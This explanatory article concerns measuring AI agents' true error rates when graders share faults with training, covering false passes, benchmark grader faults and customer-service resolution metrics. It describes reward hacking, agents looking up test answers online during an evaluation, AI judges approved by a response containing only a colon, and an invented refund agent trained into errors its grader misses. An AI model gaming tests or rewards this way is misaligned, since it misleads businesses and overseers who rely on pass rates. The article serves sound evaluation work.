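# Estimating the real error rate of AI agents when graders and test cases overlap with training

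## What a pass rate measures and what it leaves out

An AI agent is a computer system in which a large language model carries out a task through a series of actions, such as looking up records, calling other software, writing messages and changing data. A business that runs an agent usually judges it by its pass rate, the share of cases that an automatic check marks as successful. The agent's true error rate, e, is the share of cases in which it did not achieve what the business wanted, regardless of the check's result. Suppose a retailer's agent handles 1,000 refund requests and gets 100 of them wrong, for example by refunding a coat that the customer has worn or refusing a customer who is owed money. Then e is 10%, and the true success rate, 1 − e, is 90%.

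The retailer sees only the pass rate, p, which depends on the check as well as the agent. If the developer trained the agent on similar requests or against the same check, p can rise even if the agent still makes 100 mistakes in every 1,000 requests.

### Cases, checks and rewards

A case is one request, from the customer's first message to the agent's last action. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript of a case (everything the agent wrote and did) from its outcome (the state of the world afterwards). An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

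An outcome verifier, or grader, is any automatic check that marks a finished case as pass or fail. It may compare database entries, run a test suite on code, have a second language model (an "AI judge") apply a written rubric, or wait for a customer signal such as a reopened ticket. Some papers use "verifier" more narrowly. *E-valuator* (2025) uses it to mean a model that scores each action along the way.

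Anthropic's guide outlines a grader for a refund agent. The database must show a resolved ticket and a processed refund, the log must show an identity check and a payment of at most $100, and an AI judge must find the reply clear, kind and grounded in the refund policy. Only the judge's policy check bears on whether the customer was entitled to the refund. The retailer in the example uses a simpler program that recomputes the amount due from the order record and compares it with the card payment. It passes the refund for the worn coat because the order record doesn't mention wear. It fails a case in which the customer happily took store credit, because it checks only for card payments.

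Developers often train the agent with the same kind of check. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a number called the training reward, and training makes high-reward attempts more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check sets the reward to 1 if it accepts the attempt and 0 if not. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces the term to the training recipe of the language model Tülu 3 and credits the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with popularising the method.

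The average reward in RLVR is a pass rate. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) expresses the training objective as the probability of acceptance and points out that it does not distinguish right results from wrong ones that the verifier accepts. Raising the reward without achieving the intended result is reward hacking. Verifier overlap occurs when the business then measures the agent with the verifier that supplied the agent's reward or feedback, or with one that errs in the same way.

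The usual protection is held-out data, meaning cases that the developer keeps out of training, tuning and the choice between model versions. The US standards agency NIST announced an evaluation programme in July 2026 that, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, relies on datasets that model developers cannot access. Held-out data guards against contamination, in which test cases, their answers or close variants reach the agent, either in training or during the test. Hamin and Edelman, of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found agents that searched the internet for answers and walkthroughs during a cybersecurity test.

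Test cases, graders and labels each need to be held out from training separately. The retailer can test on requests that arrived this morning and still have full verifier overlap if it grades them with the same verifier it used in training.

### Four kinds of finished case

Every result is right or wrong, and the verifier accepts or rejects it. For the refund agent the counts are:

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
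|---|---|---|---|
| Right result | 882 (true passes) | 18 (false fails) | 900 |
| Wrong result | 10 (false passes) | 90 (true fails) | 100 |
| Total | 892 | 108 | 1,000 |

"False pass" and "false fail" are clumsier than "false positive" and "false negative", but less ambiguous, because papers differ on which result counts as positive. Gupta and Joshi use "false positive" for a wrong result that the verifier rewards, while *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) uses it for a correct result that is rejected, because it treats "unmet" as the positive finding.

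Two rates describe the verifier. The true-pass rate, s, is the share of right results that it accepts, here 882 of 900, or 98%. The false-pass rate, f, is the share of wrong results that it accepts, here 10 of 100, or 10%. Right results make up a fraction 1 − e of all cases, and the verifier accepts a fraction s of them. Wrong results make up a fraction e, and it accepts a fraction f of those. Accepted cases come from one group or the other, so the two products add up to the pass rate:

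p = (1 − e)s + ef

With the refund numbers, p = 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.892. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula for AI judges, using the medical terms sensitivity (s) and specificity (1 − f).

The measured error, 1 − p, is 10.8%, close to the true 10%. The measurement is good for this agent in this month, but partly by luck, because the grader's two kinds of mistake partly cancel. The 18 false fails raise the measured error and the 10 false passes lower it, so the retailer counts 100 + 18 − 10 = 108 failures.

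### When the two errors cancel, and when they don't

The balance between false fails and false passes depends on how often the agent is right. If the agent gets 300 of 1,000 cases wrong, the same verifier accepts 686 right results and 30 wrong ones, so the measured error is 28.4% instead of 30%. If the agent gets only 20 wrong, the measured error is 3.8%, nearly twice the true 2%. Lee and colleagues give the crossover as a true success rate of f / (f + 1 − s), where f is the share of wrong results the verifier accepts and s is the share of right results it accepts. For this verifier, the crossover is 83.3%. The measured error is too low below that rate and too high above it.

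Rearranging the identity gives p = s − (s − f)e. The difference s − f is Youden's J, a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups. Here J is 0.88, so each percentage point cut from the true error rate adds only 0.88 points to the pass rate. *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark for generating verifier programs, ranks them on this quantity under another name, scaled so that a verifier that always gives the same verdict scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. J is a better guide than the share of verdicts that are correct. A verifier that accepts everything is correct in 90% of the refund cases, but its J is zero and it gives every agent a pass rate of 100%.

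Cancellation can also hide a much worse verifier. Across 1,083 runs in *TeamBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work in separate roles, AI verifiers accepted 49.4% of incomplete work and rejected 6.6% of valid work. At those rates, a verifier would accept about 841 of the refund agent's right results and 49 of its wrong ones. The pass rate would be 89.0%, close to the earlier 89.2%, but five times as many bad refunds would count as successes.

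A worse agent can get the same pass rate. If a verifier accepts 98% of right results and half of the wrong ones, an agent that gets 183 of 1,000 refunds wrong also scores 89.2%. This pass rate is consistent with a true error rate of 10% or 18%, and you can't tell which from the pass rate alone.

Graders in real benchmarks pass some wrong answers and fail some right ones. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that returns empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark. Some of those tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and an agent that does nothing leaves the database in the same state as one that correctly refuses.

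Faults in a benchmark can also make a pass rate too low. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing published computational results. A researcher then found faults, including that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". After repairs, and with a less restrictive software scaffold around the model, Anthropic measured 95%. The scaffold accounts for an unknown part of that gain, so grader error doesn't explain all of it.

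The same verifier can both accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports Datacurve's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark that grades software fixes by running tests. The tests accepted 8.5% of wrong fixes and rejected 24% of correct ones, according to an AI judge. At those rates, the refund agent's measured error rate would be about 31%, three times the real one.

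A single quality score also does not show which mistakes a verifier tends to make. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, two verifiers had no clear difference in F1, a common score that weighs wrong acceptances and wrong rejections equally. But one rejected about 45 more criteria per run than the other that human reviewers had judged met.

### How many mistakes get through, and how many passes are mistakes

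The false-pass rate f is the share of the agent's mistakes that the verifier passes. A manager looking at a list of passed cases wants to know what share of them are wrong, which is the wrong-pass share, ef / p. For the refund agent, f is 10% and the wrong-pass share is 10 of 892, or 1.1%. The wrong-pass share also depends on how often the agent is wrong. With 300 wrong cases and the same verifier, it rises to 4.2% while f stays at 10%.

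*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) gives real counts for agents run on retail tasks from τ²-bench, the successor of τ-bench, where a hidden check of the final result decides which cases are right. The verifier was the same model as the agent, read at most the last eight messages, and had no access to the database. The agent got 92 of 229 cases right, and the verifier rejected 16 of these. Of the 137 wrong cases, the verifier rejected 83 and passed 48, and the agent never declared the other 6 finished. The pass rate was 54%, and the true success rate was 40%.

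| False passes as a share of | Refund agent | Zhang and colleagues, retail |
|---|---|---|
| wrong results (f) | 10 of 100 = 10% | 48 of 137 = 35% |
| accepted results (wrong-pass share) | 10 of 892 = 1.1% | 48 of 124 = 39% |
| all cases | 10 of 1,000 = 1% | 48 of 229 = 21% |

Zhang and colleagues call the 21% the "false-pass rate". The name is reasonable for estimating the cost of mistakes per case, but a reader who confuses it with f will think the verifier was much stricter than it was. Anyone who quotes such a rate should give the denominator.

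A rising pass rate is no evidence that the wrong-pass share is falling. Moya and colleagues show that nothing in the arithmetic forces a trade-off between them, so both can go up together. They also prove that better record-keeping cannot reveal the problem. Suppose that the developer logs every prompt, every response and every verdict. Compare a world in which all accepted results are right with one in which some are wrong. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both, so the logs look the same, and any alarm built on them goes off as often in the clean world as in the other. (Their model assumes a verifier that never rejects a right result.)

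An audit label can break the tie. It is a judgment of right or wrong that is made by a trusted method and does not depend on the verifier. Audit labels also provide the data needed to correct a pass rate.

### What a reported rate takes for granted

The values of s and f depend on both the verifier and the particular stream of results it checks. Zhang and colleagues' verifier rejected 17% of correct results in retail and 41% in a small airline pilot (7 of 17). A retailer that uses an earlier study of its verifier to support an announced 89% success rate therefore relies on several kinds of independence.

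The test cases must be new to the agent. Otherwise, the pass rate p may be accurate for the test but a poor predictor of how the agent will handle next month's requests. Contamination breaks this assumption. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every frontier model tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some of the benchmark's coding tasks.

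The identity for p holds for any set of cases if s and f are measured on that same set. Reusing an f measured on an older agent's mistakes is safe only if the new agent's mistakes are equally easy to catch, so the grader's errors must not depend on what the agent has learned. Gupta and Joshi call a verifier's error random when it depends only on whether the result is right, and systematic when it depends on some property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. Training against the verifier breaks the assumption when the agent learns to produce a property that makes the verifier accept wrong results, which raises f above the value measured on the older agent.

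Finally, the labels that the retailer uses to check the grader must come from a separate source. If they come from a model that misses worn coats as the verifier does, its labels will match the verifier's verdicts on those refunds, and the estimate of f will be too low.

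## How business outcomes are checked and how often the checks are wrong

The refund agent's grader misjudges the worn coat and store credit cases because it checks only the order record and the card payments. Verifiers that check other evidence make different mistakes. Most verifiers are one of four kinds, and the table shows how each would grade the worn coat case, in which the agent should have refused the refund.

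| Check | What it reads | What counts as success | The worn-coat refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database comparison | The records after the agent finishes | They match the records that a reference solution leaves | Fails, if the author of the reference knew about the wear |
| Test suite | The results of running programs on the agent's output | The tests pass | Passes, unless someone wrote a test for wear |
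| AI judge with a rubric | The transcript or the finished work | The judge finds the listed criteria met | Fails only if the wear comes up in what the judge receives |
| Live signal | What the customer does next | The customer doesn't ask for more help | Passes, because the customer got the money |

### Comparing the final state of a database

In τ-bench and τ²-bench, a simulated customer makes a request, and the agent responds by writing messages and calling tools that read or change a database. When the conversation ends, the grader resets the data, replays the reference actions and compares the result with the state the agent left. The agent's actions can differ from the reference actions as long as they produce the same final state. This comparison needs a reference solution for every case, so it suits prepared test cases better than live traffic.

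The comparison misses anything that doesn't change the database. For example, the τ-bench policies forbid the agent from calling a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn, but *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) points out that the database check does not cover this rule. Similarly, when a customer asks for information and the reference solution only looks things up, an agent passes the database check by leaving the database unchanged, even if it told the customer something false.

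τ²-bench also requires certain text in some of the agent's replies, and that text can be wrong. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a customer who cancels two flight reservations and asks what the remaining ones cost. They cost $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answered $708. It had also called the right tools and left the database in the right state. The grader failed it because it required the figure 1628, a total that includes reservations the customer had just asked to cancel.

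Sometimes the comparison never happens. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) audited two public leaderboards, including the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). HAL ran nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks under two scaffolds, Tool-Calling, which was written for the benchmark, and Generalist, which is general-purpose. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling. A general-purpose agent therefore appeared to do much worse on a specialised job.

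The gap came from how the conversations ended. τ-bench grades a conversation only if the agent calls a tool that ends it, such as a transfer to a human, or if the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. Generalist usually sent one closing message and quit. The simulated customer usually didn't reply with the signal, so the grader didn't run, and HAL recorded the case as a failure. The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's conversations and 51% of Generalist's. When Liu graded the ungraded conversations under the benchmark's rule, Generalist's success rate rose from 30% to 43%, which tied it with Tool-Calling.

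If the retailer's grader ran on only 51% of refund cases, regardless of their result, and the system counted the rest as failures, the pass rate would fall from 89.2% to 45.5%. Nobody could tell from the pass rate alone that the agent was as good as before. Any report of a pass rate should therefore include the share of cases graded.

The two scaffolds tie under the benchmark's rule, but that doesn't show that equally many customers got a right answer. Most of Generalist's gain came from tasks that only require looking things up, which the benchmark passes if the database is unchanged. The evidence is firmer for tasks that require a change to the database. Generalist's pass rate on those rose from 28% to 33%, and in each of the 23 conversations that newly passed, the agent's own tool calls include the required change.

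Liu also found that HAL's records mixed the grader's actions with the agent's. When the grader replayed the reference solution, the software added those steps to the agent's list of actions, which happened in 68% of 2,334 public airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had called no tools, yet the record showed the complete reference solution. Anyone auditing these cases from the stored list would have concluded that the agent had carried out the whole solution. HAL's maintainers confirmed the errors within five weeks and added warnings to the leaderboard, but did not change the archived numbers.

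Updating a grader can change its verdicts on the same conversations. One release of τ²-bench changed the success criteria for 14 of its 50 airline tasks. When Liu applied the new criteria to 800 old conversations, 77 verdicts flipped, some in each direction, and the models' scores moved by between −7 and +2.5 points. In the telecom tasks, the re-grading command did not detect the mode in which four files had been recorded, so it rebuilt the test environment without some of its tools. The scores for those files fell by 59 to 82 points, and no error stopped the run. A retailer that updates its grader in March can't compare March's pass rate with February's until it has re-graded a batch of February's cases with the new version and looked at which verdicts changed.

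### Test suites and other programmed checks

A test suite runs the agent's work on inputs the test author chose and checks the results. It can go wrong by checking too little or by checking for details that nobody asked for.

SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark of software fixes, has both problems. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious, and OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two separate ways. In one review, AI agents that could run the code investigated each task, and a researcher made the final decision. That review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers looked at each task and found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. A separate audit, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is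 even worse*, estimated that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable because of ambiguities or had tests that were too narrow.

These are shares of tasks, and they can't be converted into s or f because a broken task can still produce a correct verdict, for instance when a model writes nonsense and fails an unfair test. But the share of broken tasks does limit what a high score can mean. The best models went from 23.3% to 80.3% on this benchmark in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the benchmark. Some of those passes may be incomplete fixes that weak tests failed to catch. To pass a test that required an unstated detail, the model must have guessed the detail or already known it.

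The two reviews differed most on weak tests. The engineers flagged 9.4% of the benchmark for them, and the agent-assisted review flagged only 4.1%. The gap is a little worrying for anyone who plans to have AI agents audit a grader, because weak tests are the ones that produce false passes.

Programmed checks on office documents can be weaker still. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Scale AI, which builds training data and evaluations. The researchers used coding models to generate 603 programmed verifiers, all of which passed the usual sanity check of giving full marks to the reference answer. Then, in 38 tasks, they changed the most important number in the finished document, an error that would make the document worthless to whoever ordered it. None of the 38 verifiers failed the document. In 25 cases the score stayed at a perfect 1.0. In the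 other 13, the verifier marked down the item containing the error but averaged it with many others, so the total score fell by between 0.4% and 10.7%.

f was therefore 100% for this one kind of error. The researchers planted all 38 errors and deliberately chose the worst kind, so the result doesn't give f for the mistakes that agents make on their own. It does show that passing the sanity check means little, since a verifier that accepts everything would also give the reference answer full marks. Shi and colleagues recommend testing every verifier on deliberately damaged work, and failing the whole document if a core fact is wrong. The retailer could test its grader this way in an afternoon by changing the amounts on 50 correct refunds and counting how many the grader still accepts.

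*Veritas* (2026) searches existing verifiers for faults that make them accept wrong work or reject correct work. An AI agent reads the verifier's source code, lists the points where a verdict could change, and reports suspected faults. A second agent tries to refute each one. A fault counts as confirmed only after someone has run a counterexample against the real verifier, because a language model can easily produce a convincing description of a bug that isn't there. *Veritas* confirmed faults in the official verifiers of six benchmarks. One of them graded lists of genes and calculated precision over the true genes only, so an agent could name any number of wrong genes without lowering its precision score.

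### AI judges with a rubric

An AI judge can assess qualities that are hard to check with code, such as whether a reply is clear or an argument is coherent. Its error rate depends heavily on which model is used.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* had four models judge τ-bench conversations by two agents and compared the models' verdicts with the database result. GPT-5 mini accepted 57% of the failed conversations and rejected 19% of the successful ones. GPT-6 Sol accepted only 7% of the failures but rejected 79% of the successes. For Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, both error rates were between 25% and 42%. At these rates, GPT-5 mini would pass the refund agent, which is right 90% of the time, in 78.6% of cases, and GPT-6 Sol would pass it in 19.6%. Youden's J, the share of successes accepted minus the share of failures accepted, is 0.24 for GPT-5 mini and 0.14 for GPT-6 Sol. Claude Opus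 5.5 has the highest J of the four, at 0.47, about half that of the retailer's simple program.

Some of this is a disagreement about what success means. The judges were told to check whether the agent had followed the policy, which includes the rule against calling a tool and replying in the same turn. A strict judge rejects a conversation that breaks the rule, but the database comparison accepts it. If one agent breaks the rule more often than another, the judge's apparent error rate will differ between them. A developer who relied on one frontier judge to choose between the two agents would have shipped the one with the worse database results. Whether that choice was a mistake depends on whether the business cares about the rule. The retailer has to settle questions like this before it measures s and f, or it will count disagreements about what success means as grader errors.

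A judge can also lack the evidence it needs. Shi and colleagues gave an AI judge a financial memo they knew was perfect, and it gave the memo a score of 0.5. The software that prepared the memo for the judge had extracted the text and tables but not the charts. The judge marked the chart items as correct even though it stated that it couldn't verify them. After the researchers added a model that could process the charts, the perfect memo scored 0.98. The judge also caught a real mistake, a bar that showed a loss as a gain, and cut the score of the document containing it to 0.35.

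One judge scored three identical copies of the same work 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175. If the pass mark falls within a range like that, whether the work passes depends partly on chance. Running the judge several times shows how much its scores vary, but doesn't correct an error it makes every time.

The software around the judge also affects the error rate. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, two verifiers used the same language model, Gemini 3 Flash, but one accepted about 181 more unmet criteria per run over the test set than the other. The two did not clearly differ in the number of met criteria they rejected. An error rate published for Gemini 3 Flash as a judge would therefore be of little use to someone who has built a different verifier on the same model.

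One way to improve an AI judge is to give it less to decide. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of phone-assistant tasks such as updating contacts and booking cabs. Its verifier compares every agent action that changes something with reference actions that people wrote. It requires an exact match for rigid fields such as ID numbers, and uses an AI judge only for flexible text such as the wording of a message. It also checks the order and timing of these actions, but doesn't limit how often the agent looks things up.

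The researchers tested this verifier, and an AI judge working alone, on 450 runs that people had labelled:

| | Gaia2's verifier | AI judge alone |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that agree with the human label | 98% | 72% |
| Right runs that it accepts (s) | 95% | 83% |
| Accepted runs that are wrong (wrong-pass share) | 1% | 47% |

The false-pass rates aren't published, but they can be inferred from the figures that are. The judge alone accepted roughly a third of the wrong runs, while Gaia2's verifier accepted fewer than 1%. Using the verifier takes extra work because reference actions must be written for each scenario. It also fails agents that reach an equally good result through different changes, because it requires the same tools and the same number of calls as the reference actions.

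### Customers who stop writing

Live cases have no reference solution, so companies look at what the customer does next. Several providers now charge for each resolved conversation, so the definition of "resolved" affects the bill. Intercom charges $0.99 for each conversation that its agent Fin resolves, and Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* sets out the rules. HubSpot charges $0.50. Zendesk introduced a tiered system in May 2026, and Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions* defines a resolution ahead of future changes to billing.

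| Provider | What counts as resolved | If the customer goes silent |
|---|---|---|
| Intercom | Fin gave an answer and the customer asked for no further help | Counts, as an "assumed resolution" |
| HubSpot | The agent gave support and didn't hand over to a human for 72 hours | Counts |
| Zendesk | No follow-up for 72 hours, and an AI model finds from the text that the agent met the request | Counts if the AI model agrees; otherwise the conversation is "contained" and free |
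| Atlassian | A complete answer, no handover or new work item, and an AI judge finds the conversation resolved | Depends on the judge |

Intercom charges for a conversation if Fin gives an answer and the customer leaves without asking for more help, even if the customer leaves in frustration. It doesn't charge if Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer never replies. Intercom can also count a conversation as resolved, and charge for it, after the customer has asked for a person. This happens if the business has set Fin to collect information before the handover and the customer stops replying at that point. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help.

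When a customer's silence counts as success, nearly all refund mistakes in the customer's favour pass, and these are the mistakes that the retailer pays for. A customer wrongly refunded for a worn coat has no reason to write again, and may well reply "Ok thanks", which Fin's rules treat as confirmation. A customer who was rightly refused is more likely to argue, which can cause a correct decision to be counted as a failure. A customer who was wrongly refused may complain or may give up. Having an AI model read the conversation, as Zendesk does, helps only if the mistake shows in the text.

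A resolution rate also depends on which conversations reach the agent and stay with it. Fin calculates its rate over conversations in which Fin was involved. The financial company Nubank tracks a self-service rate, the share of support needs that it resolves without escalation to a human (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026, *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*). Gupta and colleagues note that a company can usually improve satisfaction by accepting a lower self-service rate, for example by sending hard cases and frustrated customers straight to people. A change in routing can therefore change both satisfaction and the self-service rate while the agent stays the same.

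Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied 680,676 support chats on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao in August 2024. In 43% of them, the customer contacted the platform again about the same issue within seven days. Human workers handled more than 90% of the chats, so the figure isn't an error rate for AI. A repeat contact also doesn't always mean there was a mistake, since the customer may only want to know when the money will arrive. Still, a rule that counts a problem as solved when the chat ends would be wrong very often on this platform.

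The experiment also compared workers who supervised an AI agent with workers who handled all their chats themselves. The AI agent had little effect on how often customers came back, but it substantially lowered the ratings of the chats that were eligible for it. A company that tracked only repeat contacts would have concluded that little had changed. Ratings are also incomplete, because customers rated only 17% of chats.

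Intercom's correction for returning customers covers only those who come back to the same conversation. In *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (evidueMaker, 2026), a forum user considering a product in this area asked how many customers email or phone instead. Nobody in the thread had a measured rate. One participant with about 2,000 conversations a month had audited Fin's resolutions and typically found only a handful in which the customer was still struggling, mostly after good advice that the customer hadn't followed or hadn't liked. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a much smaller business judged that Fin hadn't solved 9 of the 16 tickets Intercom marked as resolved by it. Fin was involved in 40 tickets, so this would cut its resolution rate from 40% to 17.5%. These are anecdotes, and I wouldn't expect either result to hold for another business.

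A sensible method in the thread is to export the resolved conversations, match them by customer with emails, calls and new chats over the next 72 hours and the next seven days, and read a sample of the matches to separate old problems from new ones. If the agent can issue refunds, the payment system needs checking too, because a customer can leave happy after reading that a refund is on its way even if the payment never went through.

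Expert review of live conversations gives a more direct estimate, though it depends on what the experts look for. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) reports a live comparison in which a support agent had an automation rate of 80.8%. Experts judged whether the agent's responses and actions addressed the customer's needs, and found at least one error in 9.3% of interactions, compared with 25.9% in the control group. A separate review of 722 conversation segments counted only critical errors and found them in 0.7%. After launch, the automation rate rose to between 84% and 88%, but that doesn't show whether the error rate rose or fell.

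### Why some checks reject right answers and others accept wrong ones

Rules that compare an agent's final answer with a stored one rarely accept a wrong answer, because a wrong answer seldom matches the stored one by chance. In the research that Gupta and Joshi surveyed, at most 1% of the answers that rule-based mathematics checkers accepted were wrong. But the checkers accepted only 86% to 93% of right answers on average, and only 35% to 58% on general-science questions. A right answer can be written in many forms, such as "1/2" and "0.5", and a rule matches only some of them.

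Test suites, by contrast, usually err by passing faulty programs. A correct program passes whatever inputs the tests use, but a faulty one also passes unless a test reaches the fault. When researchers expanded the tests in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, to 80 times their original number, measured success fell by up to 28.9%.

AI judges also mostly lean towards accepting answers. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. This is probably because a wrong answer can look much like a right one, with the same format, confident tone and technical vocabulary. Gupta and Joshi also cite cases in which researchers got AI judges to approve a response containing only a colon.

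Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a verifier is too strict or too lenient depends on what it checks and who built it. A check is too strict when it demands more than the task does. For example, a test that insists on a particular class name is in effect an answer-matching rule. This explains why, in Datacurve's audit, SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected a larger share of correct fixes than they accepted of wrong ones. In another project that the survey covers, 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote for code repairs were defective and rejected the reference fix. Answer matching can also be too lenient. One checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or larger. A model-based verifier called AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Database comparison can err in either direction, since it is strict about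 the records and lenient about everything else.

*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes another exception. The developers of a test suite for software tasks found 28 defects in it, of which 24 made tests reject correct work and 2 made them accept incorrect work. They had first blamed the model in all but one case. Running the reference program through the tests hadn't exposed the defects, because that only checks whether the tests agree with the reference. So the developers also solved every case exactly as the written specification tells the agent to, and recorded the remaining error. If a solution that follows the specification misses the required accuracy, the test is at fault.

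Counts like 24 against 2 also depend on which verdicts people check. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 runs in which agents had operated websites or desktop software and the benchmark had recorded a failure. Of these verdicts, 23 (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 cases the checker had rejected valid work, and in 7 the task was impossible, for example because a search engine had blocked the agent. The checker had rejected valid work in 5 of 23 runs on WebArena, which checks answers and the state of web pages, and in none of 24 on WorkArena, which checks the records of business software. The sample contained no passes, so it gives no information about false passes.

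The 15.3% is a share of failures, which is easy to mistake for the share of correct results that are rejected. The retailer's refund grader rejects 108 cases, 18 of which are correct, so its equivalent figure is 16.7%. The same grader rejects only 2% of all correct results.

Developers have a reason to inspect the grader when their agent fails, but most don't inspect it when the agent passes. Lists of known grader faults therefore probably understate false passes, even for graders whose known faults are mostly false fails.

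### Acceptance by the person who needs the work

The true error rate, e, depends on what the business wanted, and sometimes an evaluator can ask the person who would use the work. In open-source software this is the maintainer, who reviews each proposed change and either merges it into the project or sends it back. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 AI-written changes without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. The changes were attempts at tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and the main analysis used those that had passed the benchmark's tests.

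Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' changes that passed the tests. This estimate accounts for maintainers' strictness. METR also gave them human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they approved only 68% of those, so METR divided the agents' merge rates by 0.68. The adjusted merge rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, compared with 35 points before the adjustment.

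Whether these rejected changes are false passes depends on what the business wanted. Some didn't fix the problem or broke other code, so they count as wrong on any definition. Others worked but were badly written or didn't follow the project's conventions, which the tests don't check. A company that only needs a working fix could accept them, but one that has to maintain the code for years might not. The tests made far fewer mistakes when they rejected changes. Maintainers also reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid work for only one issue. So here, as usual, the tests mostly erred by accepting too much.

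The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may well be different for current agents. They also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would revise the change after the maintainer's comments, so METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what the agents could do. Some evidence suggests that test scores were rising 9.6 points a year faster than merge rates, but the difference is unclear if the comparison includes only the best models of their time.

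The 68% figure means that the maintainers rejected nearly a third of the changes their projects had once accepted, so the verdicts of a business's own reviewers can be wrong too. Suppose a manager at the retailer checks 1,000 refunds by hand, and 100 of them are wrong. If she catches all 100 but also rejects 5% of the correct refunds, she will report 145 errors.

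## What training against the verifier does to its errors

Suppose the retailer trains its refund agent on thousands of past requests and uses the grader's verdicts as the reward. The agent still gets 100 of 1,000 refunds wrong afterwards, but the mistakes are different. It used to pay the wrong amount fairly often, which the grader caught. Now it nearly always pays the amount in the order record. But when a customer returns a coat and a replacement is already on its way, the agent often refunds the money without canceling the replacement. The grader checks only the payment, so it passes these cases.

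| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right results accepted | 882 | 882 |
| Right results rejected | 18 | 18 |
| Wrong results accepted | 10 | 60 |
| Wrong results rejected | 90 | 40 |
| Pass rate (p) | 89.2% | 94.2% |
| Measured error (1 − p) | 10.8% | 5.8% |
| True error rate (e) | 10% | 10% |
| False-pass rate (f) | 10% | 60% |
| Wrong-pass share | 1.1% | 6.4% |

The measured error has almost halved, but the retailer is no better off. The grader's code hasn't changed, but its Youden's J has dropped from 0.88 to 0.38, so a correction that relies on the old f no longer works. These numbers are invented. Some experiments on real models have found large shifts of this kind, and others have found almost none.

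### Why the false-pass rate moves

The false-pass rate is an average over kinds of mistake. If a share w₁ of the agent's mistakes are of one kind and the grader passes a fraction f₁ of those, and so on for the other kinds, then

f = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Training changes the weights because they depend on the agent, whereas f₁ and f₂ depend on the grader. In the example, the grader catches all mistakes of some kinds and none of others, so f is the share of mistakes that are of the kinds it misses. That share rose from 10% to 60%.

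Most of the experiments below used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model attempts the same case several times, and training makes each attempt more or less likely depending on whether its reward is above or below the group's average. For example, a model might make eight attempts at refunding a coat when a replacement is on order. Three pay the wrong amount and get a reward of 0. Five pay the right amount and get a reward of 1, but three of those five fail to cancel the replacement. The average reward is 0.625, so training pushes all five passing attempts up by the same amount and pushes the other three down. This makes wrong amounts rarer, but it doesn't favour the two fully correct attempts over the three that left the replacement on order.

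The worn coat is a harder case because the grader wrongly passes a refund and fails the correct refusal, so training pushes the agent directly towards the mistake.

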